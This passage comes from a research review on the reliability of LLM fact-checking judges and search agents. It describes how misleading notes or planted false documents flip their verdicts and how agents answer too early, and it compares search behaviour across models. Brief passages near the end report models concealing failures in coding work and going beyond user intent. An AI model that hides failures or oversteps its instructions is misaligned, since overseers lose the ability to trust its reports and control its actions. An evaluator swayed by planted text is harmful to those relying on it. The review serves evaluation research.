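- a one-line warning that any stated verdict may be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion;
- a page of advice on checking evidence, which they distilled from the judge's past runs;
- a second pass, without tools, that overturned any "fail" verdict that did not cite a specific observed failure;
- a checklist that required the judge to cite an observed result for every requirement.

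The last column below combines the two flip rates, on the assumption that the judge is right on 75 of 100 records without a note (close to Sonnet's accuracy) and that the note always contradicts the judge's verdict.

| Repair | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Change in correct verdicts per 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6 |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | −1 |
| Page of advice | 8% | 13% | −3 |
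| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −5 |
| Checklist with citations | 16% | 19% | −7 |

The warning took the least effort of the fixes and worked best. Brown and colleagues object that it reduced helpful flips (from a wrong verdict to a right one) by 18 percentage points and harmful flips (from right to wrong) by only 13. But the judge was right three times as often as it was wrong, so many more of its verdicts were open to harmful flips, and the warning still improved its accuracy overall.

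The warning would not help if the notes were more reliable. If half of the notes contradicting the judge were right and the flip rates stayed the same, the notes would add 6 correct verdicts per 100 records without any repair, but only 3.5 with the warning. A developer who passes on notes from competent reviewers may therefore do better without it. However, only about a third of the helpful flips were based on new evidence, and in some of the others the judge merely deferred to a note that happened to be right.

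The checklist's small effect on harmful flips fits the finding about over-trust, because requiring a judge to cite evidence does little if it already had the evidence and followed the note anyway. The results for the warning and the advice probably overstate how well they work, because Brown and colleagues wrote both knowing what kind of note the judge would receive.

### Faults planted in a correct record

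Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in the work being judged and put no hints in the judge's instructions. A scripted agent handled refund requests for a simulated online shop. To make each faulty record, a program changed one step of a correct run, for example by removing the check that the customer was eligible for a refund. There were 50 faulty records for each of six types of fault, and 100 clean records. The judges had no tools and could only read the records, so the experiment tests how well they use the evidence they are given.

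Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model from 2024, read every step and had instructions to check each one against the shop's procedure. It caught 257 of the 300 faults and flagged none of the clean records. Of the 43 faults it missed, 41 were invented sentences at the end of the agent's message to the customer. One was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record mentioned no subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the record with 92% confidence.

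The program used four invented sentences in the messages. The judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 appearances. Its instructions had said that the message may assert only what the record supports. The judge had also read the message, since it mentions the message in 39 of its 41 explanations for these misses. In at least 11 of the explanations, it names the invented content and accepts it.

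This part of the experiment is closest to fact-checking, where a judge also has to compare a single statement with the evidence. It suggests that a judge can check how an agent worked and still let a false statement through. But the result comes from four sentences and one small model, and a stronger judge might catch the false statements.

The judge's instructions also affected how many faults it caught. When it was shown every step but asked to assess only the final message, it caught 6 of 50 faults in which the agent had used the wrong tool. When it was asked to check every step, it caught all 50.

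### Why a high catch rate can mean nothing

Mohammadi gave the same step-checking task to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It flagged 397 of the 400 records, including all 100 clean ones. Its recall, the share of faults caught, was 99%, compared with 86% for the 14B model, so a test using only faulty records would have favored the smaller model.

Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty record with the clean record it came from:

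paired discrimination = share of faulty records flagged − share of their clean versions flagged.

The 14B model scores 0.83 on this measure and the 8B model slightly below zero. If clean records count as true claims and faulty ones as false claims, the same subtraction over a whole test gives sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the divisor in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Another version of the 14B judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final message. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four types that leave the message unchanged. It can't have detected any of them, because its input was the same as for the clean record. It flagged them only because it tended to flag certain kinds of message, such as those that announced a full refund.

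A test for a fact-checker can use the same method. If a judge rejects the false claim that Acme's founder was born in Spain, the developer should also give it the true claim that she was born in France. If the judge rejects both, it may be rejecting any claim about the founder without checking where she was born.

Even the 14B judge, which raised no false alarms on 100 clean records, could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of all records contained faults, only about 55% of its flags would be correct.

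Planted faults can also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi used Qwen2.5 14B as the agent in 60 further runs, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these, but had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in a comparable run. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as though the matter was resolved. The planted early stops ended with a promise to get back to the customer, which makes the fault easier to spot. *trajectory-judge* covers only one simulated shop, but *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which planted failures in the records of research agents, also found that current judges were limited in assessing reasoning, tool use and final reports.

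### Evidence on both sides

A judge may have a separate label for claims whose evidence conflicts. Choosing one side anyway is an error called "cherry-pick override". The researchers who introduced the term gave four judges 285 claims from AVeriTeC and the evidence its annotators had collected. The judges did no searching, so they could not have missed evidence because of a poor query.

AVeriTeC labels 150 of these claims as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. One is that "chain migration" lets an immigrant to the United States bring in dozens of relatives. According to the evidence, immigrants cannot sponsor an aunt or a cousin directly, but a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor the citizen's siblings. A panel of three older models judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 91%.

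The four newer judges gave one-sided verdicts on 21% (Mistral Small 4), 29% (GPT-5.6 Terra), 30% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 48% (gpt-oss-120b) of the 150 claims. The prompt strongly encouraged using the "conflicting" label and included three worked examples of it. With a neutral prompt, the rates rose to 59–64%.

To test whether the judges had overlooked opposing evidence, the researchers had each judge list the evidence for and against a claim, then gave it the list in a new session and asked for a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of those cases its list contained evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of 33 one-sided verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5, 27 of 58 from gpt-oss-120b, and 13 of 37 from Mistral Small 4. These lists had a median of two opposing items.

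In another test, the researchers showed the judges the claims and evidence again without mentioning the earlier verdicts and asked whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had originally taken one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Both quoted evidence from each side every time. They reported a conflict much less often for claims on which they had correctly taken one side (8% for Terra and 12% for Sonnet). The test was too unreliable with the other two judges to support a conclusion about them.

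So for the two proprietary judges, missing or unread evidence can't explain roughly two thirds of the one-sided verdicts. These verdicts may not all be mistakes, since a judge may list a weak piece of counterevidence and reasonably decide that it doesn't matter. People also find it hard to agree on which claims belong in this category. When two reviewers examined 20 claims from the sample, one found three with a conflict that the verdict should preserve and the other found two, with no overlap. The percentages therefore measure disagreement with AVeriTeC's labels, and the rate of real errors could be lower.

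Listing the evidence first helped three of the four judges. With this change, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but it also wrongly labelled 11 more claims as conflicting when the evidence pointed one way. Much of its apparent improvement came from using the "conflicting" label more readily.

The sample also contained 35 claims with too little evidence to settle them, and the judges gave one-sided verdicts on 3 to 10 of these. Those verdicts are closer to premature ones, except that the judges could not look for more evidence. The Ostrava judges made the opposite error when they abstained on claims even though the packet contained the complete evidence.

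### From agent tasks to fact-checking

These experiments isolate the step from evidence to verdict. The conflicting-evidence study and *trajectory-judge* supply the evidence, so a skipped search can't cause a wrong verdict. Brown and colleagues let the judge gather its own evidence but compare the judge with itself on the same record. None of the three measures how often a judge with a search tool gives a verdict without using it. They do show that requiring more searches would leave many errors in place, at least for the stronger judges.

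The effects may not be the same size when judges assess claims rather than agent tasks. GPT-OSS had a higher harmful flip rate than Sonnet over all the records, but a much lower one (6% against 27%) on web research, which is the closest of Brown and colleagues' test sets to fact-checking. A developer therefore couldn't choose a robust fact-checker from results on databases or code. Even the web-research records differ from atomic claims, because the judge had to assess a whole answer against several requirements. A note can more easily change the verdict on whether "huqin" correctly identifies an erhu than on whether Alder is in France.

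A fact-checker is also more likely to encounter a misleading authority on a web page than in its instructions. In Brown and colleagues' test of error categories, a note in the instructions led Sonnet to mark 77% of the categories it had left blank, compared with 43% when the same note was in the agent's record. They did not test notes on pages that the judge had found itself.

Two studies suggest that misleading attributions can also sway models in ordinary question answering. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) attached wrong answers to endorsements from people with different levels of claimed expertise. On medical exam questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell by 2 points when the supposed endorser was least expert and by 36 points when the endorser was most expert. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared wrong answers attributed to a "verified source" with wrong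 answers from a user who claimed to be an expert. Suppressing the internal signal behind one kind of deference left most of the other in place. A judge that has learned not to defer to its user may therefore still defer to a misleading source, so developers need to test for the two separately.

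## Step-by-step records of agents that answer too early

A count of searches cannot show whether an agent answered too early, because it ignores what the searches returned. Showing that requires rating the evidence at each step and noting when the agent answered. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that answer questions with a search tool. For its benchmark, SeekBench, three experts annotated 190 traces with more than 1,800 steps. GPT-4.1-mini then applied the same scheme to 28,493 traces from seven sets of questions. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's labels agreed with the experts' at 0.73, compared with 0.81 among the experts.

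### Scoring a trace

SeekBench rates the results of each search on two yes-or-no questions. The results are sufficient (Q = 1) if they seem to contain the answer to the query, and clear (C = 1) if they are unambiguous and concern one subject. The evidence state is

E = C + Q,

so 2 means clear and sufficient, 1 means only one of the two, and 0 means neither. The ideal policy is to answer when E is 2 and at no other time. The calibration error of a trace measures the distance from that policy:

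CE = sum over k = 0, 1, 2 of P(E = k) × |P(answer | E = k) − π(k)|.

Here P(E = k) is the share of turns in state k, P(answer | E = k) is the share of those turns at which the agent answered, and π(k) is 1 for k = 2 and 0 otherwise. For a single trace, this equals the share of turns at which the agent departed from the ideal policy. It differs from the calibration error of stated confidence.

In an invented trace, an agent checks the claim that Acme's founder was born in France. The last turn contains no search, so we assume that turn keeps the state of the latest results.

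| Turn | What the agent does | What comes back | E | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "Acme founder born in France" | Two companies called Acme, neither with a founder | 0 | Continue |
| 2 | Searches for "Acme founder biography" | The founder studied in Paris | 1 | Continue |
| 3 | Answers "true" | – | 1 | Continue |

The agent departs from the policy at one turn in three, so CE = 1/3. SeekBench would also count the trace as overconfident, because the agent answered without reaching E = 2.

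The measure works less well when a claim needs several facts. Suppose another agent asks who founded Acme, where Mira was born and which country Alder is in, gets a clear answer each time and then gives its verdict. SeekBench rates each result against the query that produced it, not against the original question, so E is 2 from the first search onward. The ideal policy would have answered three turns earlier, so this careful trace gets a CE of 3/4. An agent that learned only that Mira founded Acme and then answered "true" would get 1/2, and SeekBench would not classify it as overconfident. Four of the seven question sets contain questions that need several facts.

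### How often the agents answered too early

All the agents in the table use Qwen2.5-7B. The few-shot version had worked examples in its prompt, and the last four were trained with reinforcement learning to search better. F1 here measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Agent | Answered without ever reaching E = 2 | Reached E = 2 but gave no answer | Calibration error | F1 |
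|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 | 33.5 |
| Few-shot | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 | 36.0 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 | 36.0 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 | 38.3 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 | 39.8 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 | 39.3 |

The first column is the more useful measure of premature answers. It varies almost threefold, while the calibration error barely changes, probably because calibration error also penalises agents for continuing a sound investigation. The first column probably misses some early stops on questions that need several facts. It may also include some harmless ones, such as when the results mention two films with the same title and the agent can tell which one the question means.

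Reinforcement learning seems to have made these agents more cautious, whereas in Sun and colleagues' experiment it eliminated searching. Search-R1 gave the fewest premature answers, partly because it often gave no answer.

The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence. This gap supports the ratings, although hard questions could produce both poor search results and wrong answers. The base model stopped too early, but it also made worse use of its evidence than Search-R1 did. When Search-R1 wrote answers from the evidence the base model had collected, F1 rose by 3.5 points without any further search.

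*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write software documentation, cites SeekBench as finding that agents trained by reinforcement learning answered too early in 76.5% of traces. That figure appears in a SeekBench appendix on the timing of answers, which doesn't define the denominator. The 76.5% can't be the share of all traces that ended in an answer without good evidence, because that share is 35.3% for the four trained agents together and no more than 46.1% for any of them. It may cover only traces that had not yet reached good evidence, which the appendix plots separately. The 35.3% figure is safer to use because it is clearly defined.

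### Stopping because the conversation is long

SeekBench's appendix also compares the turns at which agents answered with and without good evidence. The base and few-shot agents answered at about the same turns in both cases, as they would if they habitually answered after a certain number of turns.

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) show how a model can learn to use a conversation's length to decide when to stop. In their medical task, one model questions a simulated patient, another decides after each reply whether to stop, and a third makes the diagnosis. The researchers trained the deciding model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on examples of when to stop and when to continue. Longer conversations usually contain more information, so a model can get many of these examples right by tracking length alone. In three conversations the researchers plotted, the trained model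 became more likely to stop as the conversation grew, whatever the patient had said.

The same model without this training had the opposite fault and rarely stopped. The researchers also tested it on 102 conversations, some with a decisive exchange and others with a less useful one in its place. It chose correctly between stopping and continuing 57% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers suggest that a confident-sounding last reply could be another misleading cue, but the plotted conversations show only the effect of length.

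A long trace does not prove that an agent investigated thoroughly. In an audit of 1,267 traces, *DOGBENCH* found that in 33.1% of submissions, the agent failed to inspect decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. The causes of failure were not clearly related to trace length. An agent could stop investigating early and then spend many steps drafting and revising.

### One false document among true records

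A misleading document can make an agent stop sooner. *DRNOISE* measures this with 100 tasks in which no single true document states the answer. In one task, the agent must identify which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It can work out the answer, Brindle Components, by combining vendor lists, certificate dates and delivery times. A second set of records leads to the same answer.

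Each agent attempts every task under two conditions. In the noisy condition, the searchable collection also contains one false document, such as a trade-magazine review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier. The question and the true records stay the same. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
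|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The source's apparent authority mattered less than one might expect. In a single run, GPT-5.4 changed 84% of its correct answers after a trade review, 83% after an official audit report, and still 54% after an anonymous forum post with hedged wording.

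GPT-5.4's traces suggest that it stopped searching too soon. With the false document present, it averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records on 16 tasks, down from 45. In all 68 cases where a correct answer switched to the false one, it had retrieved at least one true record, but it had retrieved a complete set in only 10.

However, an agent that retrieves an incomplete set hasn't always answered too early. Without the false document, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks in this run, so it must have solved at least 36 without retrieving a complete set. It may have combined records from both sets or picked the most plausible candidate. Better evidence for early stopping comes from a test that put all the relevant records in the prompt along with the false document. GPT-5.4 got 91 of 100 tasks right in that test, so it could usually reject the false answer when it had all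 the relevant records.

The paper's mathematical model shows how a small tendency to stop can do a lot of damage. Suppose that refuting the false document takes m steps, that the agent stops with probability s before each search, and that each search completes a step with probability p. With no limit on searches, the chance that it reaches the refutation is

[(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]^m.

If m = 3, s = 0.2 and p = 0.5, that chance is about 30%. Halving s to 0.1 raises it to 55%. A larger search budget doesn't help, because an agent that has stopped won't use it. These values are illustrative, since *DRNOISE* does not estimate s or p from the traces.

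An agent can also reach the refutation and ignore it. The researchers examined three of GPT-5.4's failures closely:

- On a question about an experiment's code name, it stopped after two searches that had returned the same five documents. The records still allowed either answer, so this was a premature answer.
- On a question about company branches, it chose one whose battery was under maintenance, although the question required the battery to be online and a retrieved record gave its status.
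- On another supplier question, it had found by its seventh search that one supplier met every condition and that the supplier in the false document had delivered late. It searched twice more, retrieved the late delivery again and still gave the false answer.

In the last case, GPT-5.4 made nine searches, compared with five when it solved the same task without the false document. The researchers chose these three traces to illustrate different failures, so the traces don't indicate how common each failure is.

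### Premature closure in legal agents

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,414 questions about Chinese law, defines early commitment by how an agent reasons instead of what it has retrieved. It uses the term "premature closure" for settling on a conclusion before processing enough information and then only justifying it. For example, an agent might choose a criminal charge before reading all the facts and cite only the statutes that support it.

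Their automated judge applies the label only if the agent never seriously examines an alternative after committing to an answer, and its reasoning at that step defends the chosen answer without weighing the others equally. The judge does not apply the label to an agent that states its conclusion first and then analyses every option, or to one that proposes a tentative answer and checks it.

Zhou and colleagues report combined rates for procedural errors, which include premature closure, contradictions, forgotten facts and faulty tool calls. Between 46% and 93% of runs contained at least one such error, depending on the model and the program controlling it, so these figures are only upper limits for premature closure. The questions were also unusually hard, since the researchers kept closed-ended questions only if six models had failed them on all four attempts.

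Some agents may have stopped early because they were following their prompts, which included instructions to answer elementary questions without using a tool and to finish after one good web result.

### What a trace leaves out

A trace shows when an agent stopped and what it had retrieved by then, but not whether it could have answered correctly without searching. For SeekBench, Shao and colleagues reduced this problem by removing questions that agents could answer correctly without searching within three attempts. The remaining early answers are therefore more likely to be real mistakes. But this also removed many cases in which skipping the search was sensible, so SeekBench can't measure how often that happens. A better check on prior knowledge is to ask the same question many times without tools, as Zeng and colleagues did for mathematics problems.

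An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it decided. In one SeekBench trace, the agent had to find out who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother*. A search returned a passage naming the comedian Jack Dee as the winner. The agent wrote that it still had to find the winner, searched again and eventually answered "Jack Dee". A reader can't tell whether the agent had overlooked the passage or had already settled on the answer.

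On average in SeekBench, retrieved evidence supported only 8% of Search-R1's reasoning steps, compared with 27% for the few-shot agent, yet Search-R1 gave far fewer premature answers. Part of the gap in supported steps comes from the scoring rule, which counts a step that contains only a plan as unsupported. Still, an agent's written reasoning seems to be a poor guide to whether it stops at the right time.

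### How far the findings apply to fact-checking

Most of these agents had to produce an answer, while a fact-checker judges one that somebody else supplied. Premature verdicts are therefore harder to detect from accuracy alone than premature answers. A guess at an open question is usually wrong, but a judge can score well by accepting every claim if most of them are true.

Rejecting a claim can also take less evidence than answering a question. A judge can reject the claim that Orison Fabrication met both conditions after finding one record of a late delivery, but an agent asked which supplier did meet them must check every condition and rule out the other candidates. A fact-checker can therefore stop much earlier on some false claims without being premature. To use SeekBench's evidence state for fact-checking, a developer would have to rate all the evidence gathered so far against the whole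 claim.

Ten tasks in *DRNOISE* come closest to fact-checking because they ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether stated conditions hold. In one run per model, GPT-5.4, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiMo each got all ten right without the false document. When it was included, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each got four right, and DeepSeek and MiMo got none. Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate, but the weakness clearly extends to yes-or-no verdicts. The rates in SeekBench and *CaRT* are less likely to carry over to current fact-checkers because they come from 2024 models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

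## Differences between models, versions and repeated runs

How often a judge searches depends heavily on the model. In FIRE, nine models running in the same program made between 0.7 and 3.4 searches per claim. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) compared five commercial products, each with its vendor's own search tool, and found even larger differences.

The test has 400 multiple-choice questions, each with the option "not enough information", and the model decides whether to search. Half the questions concern details from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, probably after the models' training data ended. One asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half ask for widely known facts, such as which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. All five models answered at least 98.5% of these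 general questions correctly without searching, so they don't require a search.

| Product | Searched, general questions | Searched, news questions | Right, news questions | Abstained, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 83% | 14% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 83% | 16% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 42% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 64% | 26% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | unknown | unknown | 59% | 33% |

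GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast rarely searched unless they needed to. Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions it searched for, but it did not search for 152 others. It abstained on 90 of those, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. As a fact-checker, it would probably leave many claims unsettled, which is less harmful than accepting false ones.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan's main score hides that difference. For the news questions, it is

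score = (questions searched and answered correctly − questions not searched) / all questions,

except that an unsearched question doesn't count against the model if its answer is right and another language model approves its stated reason. GPT-5 mini scores 0.72, Grok 0.73 and Mistral −0.51. The formula penalises an abstention without a search as much as a wrong answer. If only Mistral's 20 wrong answers counted against it, its score would be (38 − 20) / 191, or 0.09.

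Claude 3.5 Haiku's results probably reflect the test program more than the model. Haiku abstained after 79 of its 124 recorded searches on news questions. In 31 of those cases, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, as if the search results had never reached the final answer. The program limited Haiku's output to 100 tokens and used a second call to extract the answer, and either step could have lost the search results.

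### Wording, prompts and a faulty search count

About 58% of the news questions contained an explicit reference to time, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. A model could therefore do well by searching whenever such words appear, without judging whether it needs to search. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a time cue and 82% of those without one. Grok's rate fell from 99% to 77%, and Mistral's from 34% to 2%. On questions without a cue, GPT-5 mini and Grok scored only 0.58 and 0.57.

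A fact-checker might therefore be more likely to run a search to check a claim that includes a date than an equally recent claim that doesn't. The evidence is indirect, because the questions with and without cues were about different facts. Comparing the same question with and without the date would be a better test.

The prompt could also have contributed. It told models to search only when a question needed up-to-date information or little-known facts they lacked, which gave them a reason to react to words like "recent". But a programming error left that instruction out of GPT-5 mini's prompt, and cues still affected how often that model searched.

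The same error makes the comparison between GPT-5 mini and Mistral unfair, since only Mistral's prompt, of the two, included a sentence discouraging searches. Grok's prompt also included that sentence, along with a stray one about invoice data, but Grok still searched on 90% of the news questions. The sentence is therefore unlikely to fully explain Mistral's low search rate, although Mistral may have followed it more literally than Grok did.

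Gemini's search rate is unknown because the program recorded a search whenever a response contained at least one candidate answer, and every response did. The log therefore shows a search for all 400 questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found the fault by reading their code and left Gemini out of the comparison. They had not saved the raw responses, so they could not check the search counts for Gemini or the other four products.

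Prompts can also change verdicts when no search is involved. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested models on judging research proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified 5.4% of the weak proposals and accepted all the strong ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6% of the weak ones but accepted only 74.4% of the strong ones. Anyone who used a different prompt for each model could easily mistake such a change for a difference between models.

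### Changes that the request doesn't mention

In *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested whether agents search when nothing in a request suggests that they need to. They used the database Wikidata to find 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, after the tested models' reported training cutoffs, and wrote pairs of questions about these events.

The computer scientist Tony Hoare, for example, died on 5 March 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive. The indirect question is which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages, and an agent fails if it recommends Hoare. The researchers kept an indirect question for a model only if the model recommended the person in all three of its answers with search switched off. If the model then leaves that person out when it can search, it has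 probably found news of the death.

Eight models each answered up to 200 pairs of each type. The table shows results from a shared program that gave every model the same search tool, told it the date and its training cutoff, and instructed it to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. Each cell gives accuracy on direct questions, then on indirect questions.

| Model | Deaths, low reasoning effort | Deaths, high effort | Departures, high effort |
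|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% / 26.5% | 97.0% / 60.0% | 100% / 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% / 35.5% | 100% / 94.5% | 99.5% / 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% / 44.0% | 99.5% / 75.5% | 100% / 83.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 73.5% / 31.0% | 100% / 77.5% | 100% / 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% / 77.5% | 100% / 84.0% | 100% / 93.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.5% / 78.5% | 100% / 78.5% | 100% / 87.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 93.0% / no result | 100% / 78.0% | 100% / 92.2% |
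| GLM-5.1 | 94.5% / 66.5% | 100% / 86.5% | 99.5% / 93.5% |

At high effort, every model could find nearly all the changes when asked directly, but most still recommended many people who had died. The models did better with people who had left office, perhaps because turnover in office is predictable.

Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 68% of the indirect questions about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. No other model exceeded 8% at high effort. When Opus searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time at low effort and 78% at high effort, close to the median of 82% for the other models. So its low score seems to come mainly from not searching, although the questions it searched on may have been the easier ones.

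Phukan and colleagues also used a language model to sort the failures by cause. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, at least 75% of the failures on deaths came from runs in which no query could have revealed the death, because the agent either hadn't searched at all or had searched only for other parts of the request. High effort reduced these failures by 28.9 percentage points on average, which accounts for nearly all of the 28.1-point gain in accuracy.

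In FIRE, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini searched less when it wrote out its reasoning. The newer models may have learned to use search as part of their reasoning. The tasks also differ, since reasoning about an explicit claim can lead a model to recall an answer, while reasoning about a list of possible authors can raise the question of whether they are still alive.

A judge given the atomic claim "Tony Hoare is alive" has the easier, direct version of the task. The indirect results matter more for a judge that assesses a whole answer, such as a list of people to invite, because the text doesn't include the claim that they are alive. For the same reason, splitting the answer into atomic claims wouldn't necessarily help.

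### One model can give very different results

At low effort, GPT-5.4 ranked fifth of the seven models with a result on indirect questions about deaths. At high effort, it ranked first of eight. On a set of 200 such questions shared by five models, it made no search on 58.5% at low effort and on 2.5% at high effort. A claim that GPT-5.4 searches more or less than another model is therefore uninformative unless it specifies the effort setting.

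The program that runs the model, often called a harness, also affects accuracy. Phukan and colleagues also ran most of the models with their providers' own search tools and default instructions. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 got 58.5% of the indirect questions about deaths right with Anthropic's tool and 26.5% in the shared program. At high effort, MiMo did worse with its provider's tool, getting 34.5% right compared with 78.0% in the shared program. With its provider's tool, Qwen got only 21% of even the direct questions right at low effort, but 100% at high effort.

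Differences of this size also occur outside fact-checking. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark with the benchmark's own software, or harness, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The same harness does not suit every model. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), ten models judging how innovative scientific papers were generally did better with a structured set of tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol's results fell sharply with them.

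Differences between products may also come from their search engines. In an audit of six chatbots on news questions, the research institute Stanford HAI cautioned that one of Grok 4's higher rates might reflect more aggressive web crawling rather than better retrieval. A judge with access to fewer pages may stop early because its searches return nothing useful, even if its model is no more prone to stopping early than others.

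Products can disagree even when given the same prompt and the same nominal effort setting. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz gave 997 user-submitted claims to five models with web search at medium effort. At least one model dissented on 63% of the claims. On 23%, two verdicts were at least two steps apart on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 60% of the claims "True", while Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, which always carries out several research steps, labelled only 32% "True".

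The models differ in many ways besides how much research they do, and the study has neither search counts nor human labels. It therefore can't show that more research reveals more problems with a claim, or establish whether Gemini accepted too many claims or Sonar too few.

### Successive versions of the same model

No published study seems to compare searches per claim, or the share of verdicts reached without a search, across successive versions in one model family. The studies by Phukan and colleagues and by Pathirage and Srijomkwan each include only one version per family. Lenz published an earlier edition of its study but changed the models, the verdict scale and the claims between editions, so the two editions cannot show whether any model changed. The Ostrava comparison of ten judges included more than one Qwen version, but all the judges received fixed evidence packets and did not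 search.

In SeekBench, agents built on the same small Qwen model answered without good evidence in 23% to 63% of traces, depending on their training and prompt. This is the best reason to expect differences between versions, since a vendor that retrains a model could considerably change how it searches, for better or worse.

System cards, in which developers report tests of new models, do compare versions, but on other kinds of behaviour. For instance, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report in The New Stack about tests in which OpenAI saw GPT-6.2 Astra conceal failures in coding work twice as often, but doesn't identify the model it was compared with. Hiding a failure also differs from skipping a check, since a model can do all the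 work and then misreport the result.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes an alignment test closer to fact-checking, called "Broken Search Tool". Judging by its name, it concerns what a model does when a search fails. A model could report failed searches honestly and still skip many searches that would have worked.

Scores from different system cards may not be comparable. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's results on a health benchmark because the evaluation had been misconfigured. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. If a later model's scores on the new versions were compared with Astra's original scores, any difference could come from the changes to the tests as well as from the model.

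Scores in launch announcements need similar care because they can change after publication. In copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement saved by Fortune (2026), one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and stood at 83% the next day.

A model that leads on other tests isn't necessarily a good judge, even when it has nothing to look up. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between the AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the experienced researchers' choices 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

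These results concern judgement, not searching, because the models were given both proposals. They also can't establish that one model or version is better than another. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points, so any score between about 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing. Baig and colleagues did find some signs that models consistently put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it.

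### Answers that change from day to day

Users may notice changes even when the vendor hasn't announced a new version. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. One criterion was consistency, which Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is asked in different ways.

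The first results appeared in October 2026, in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Fact-checkers annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency only "in a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. The instability seems real but less common than the report's title might suggest.

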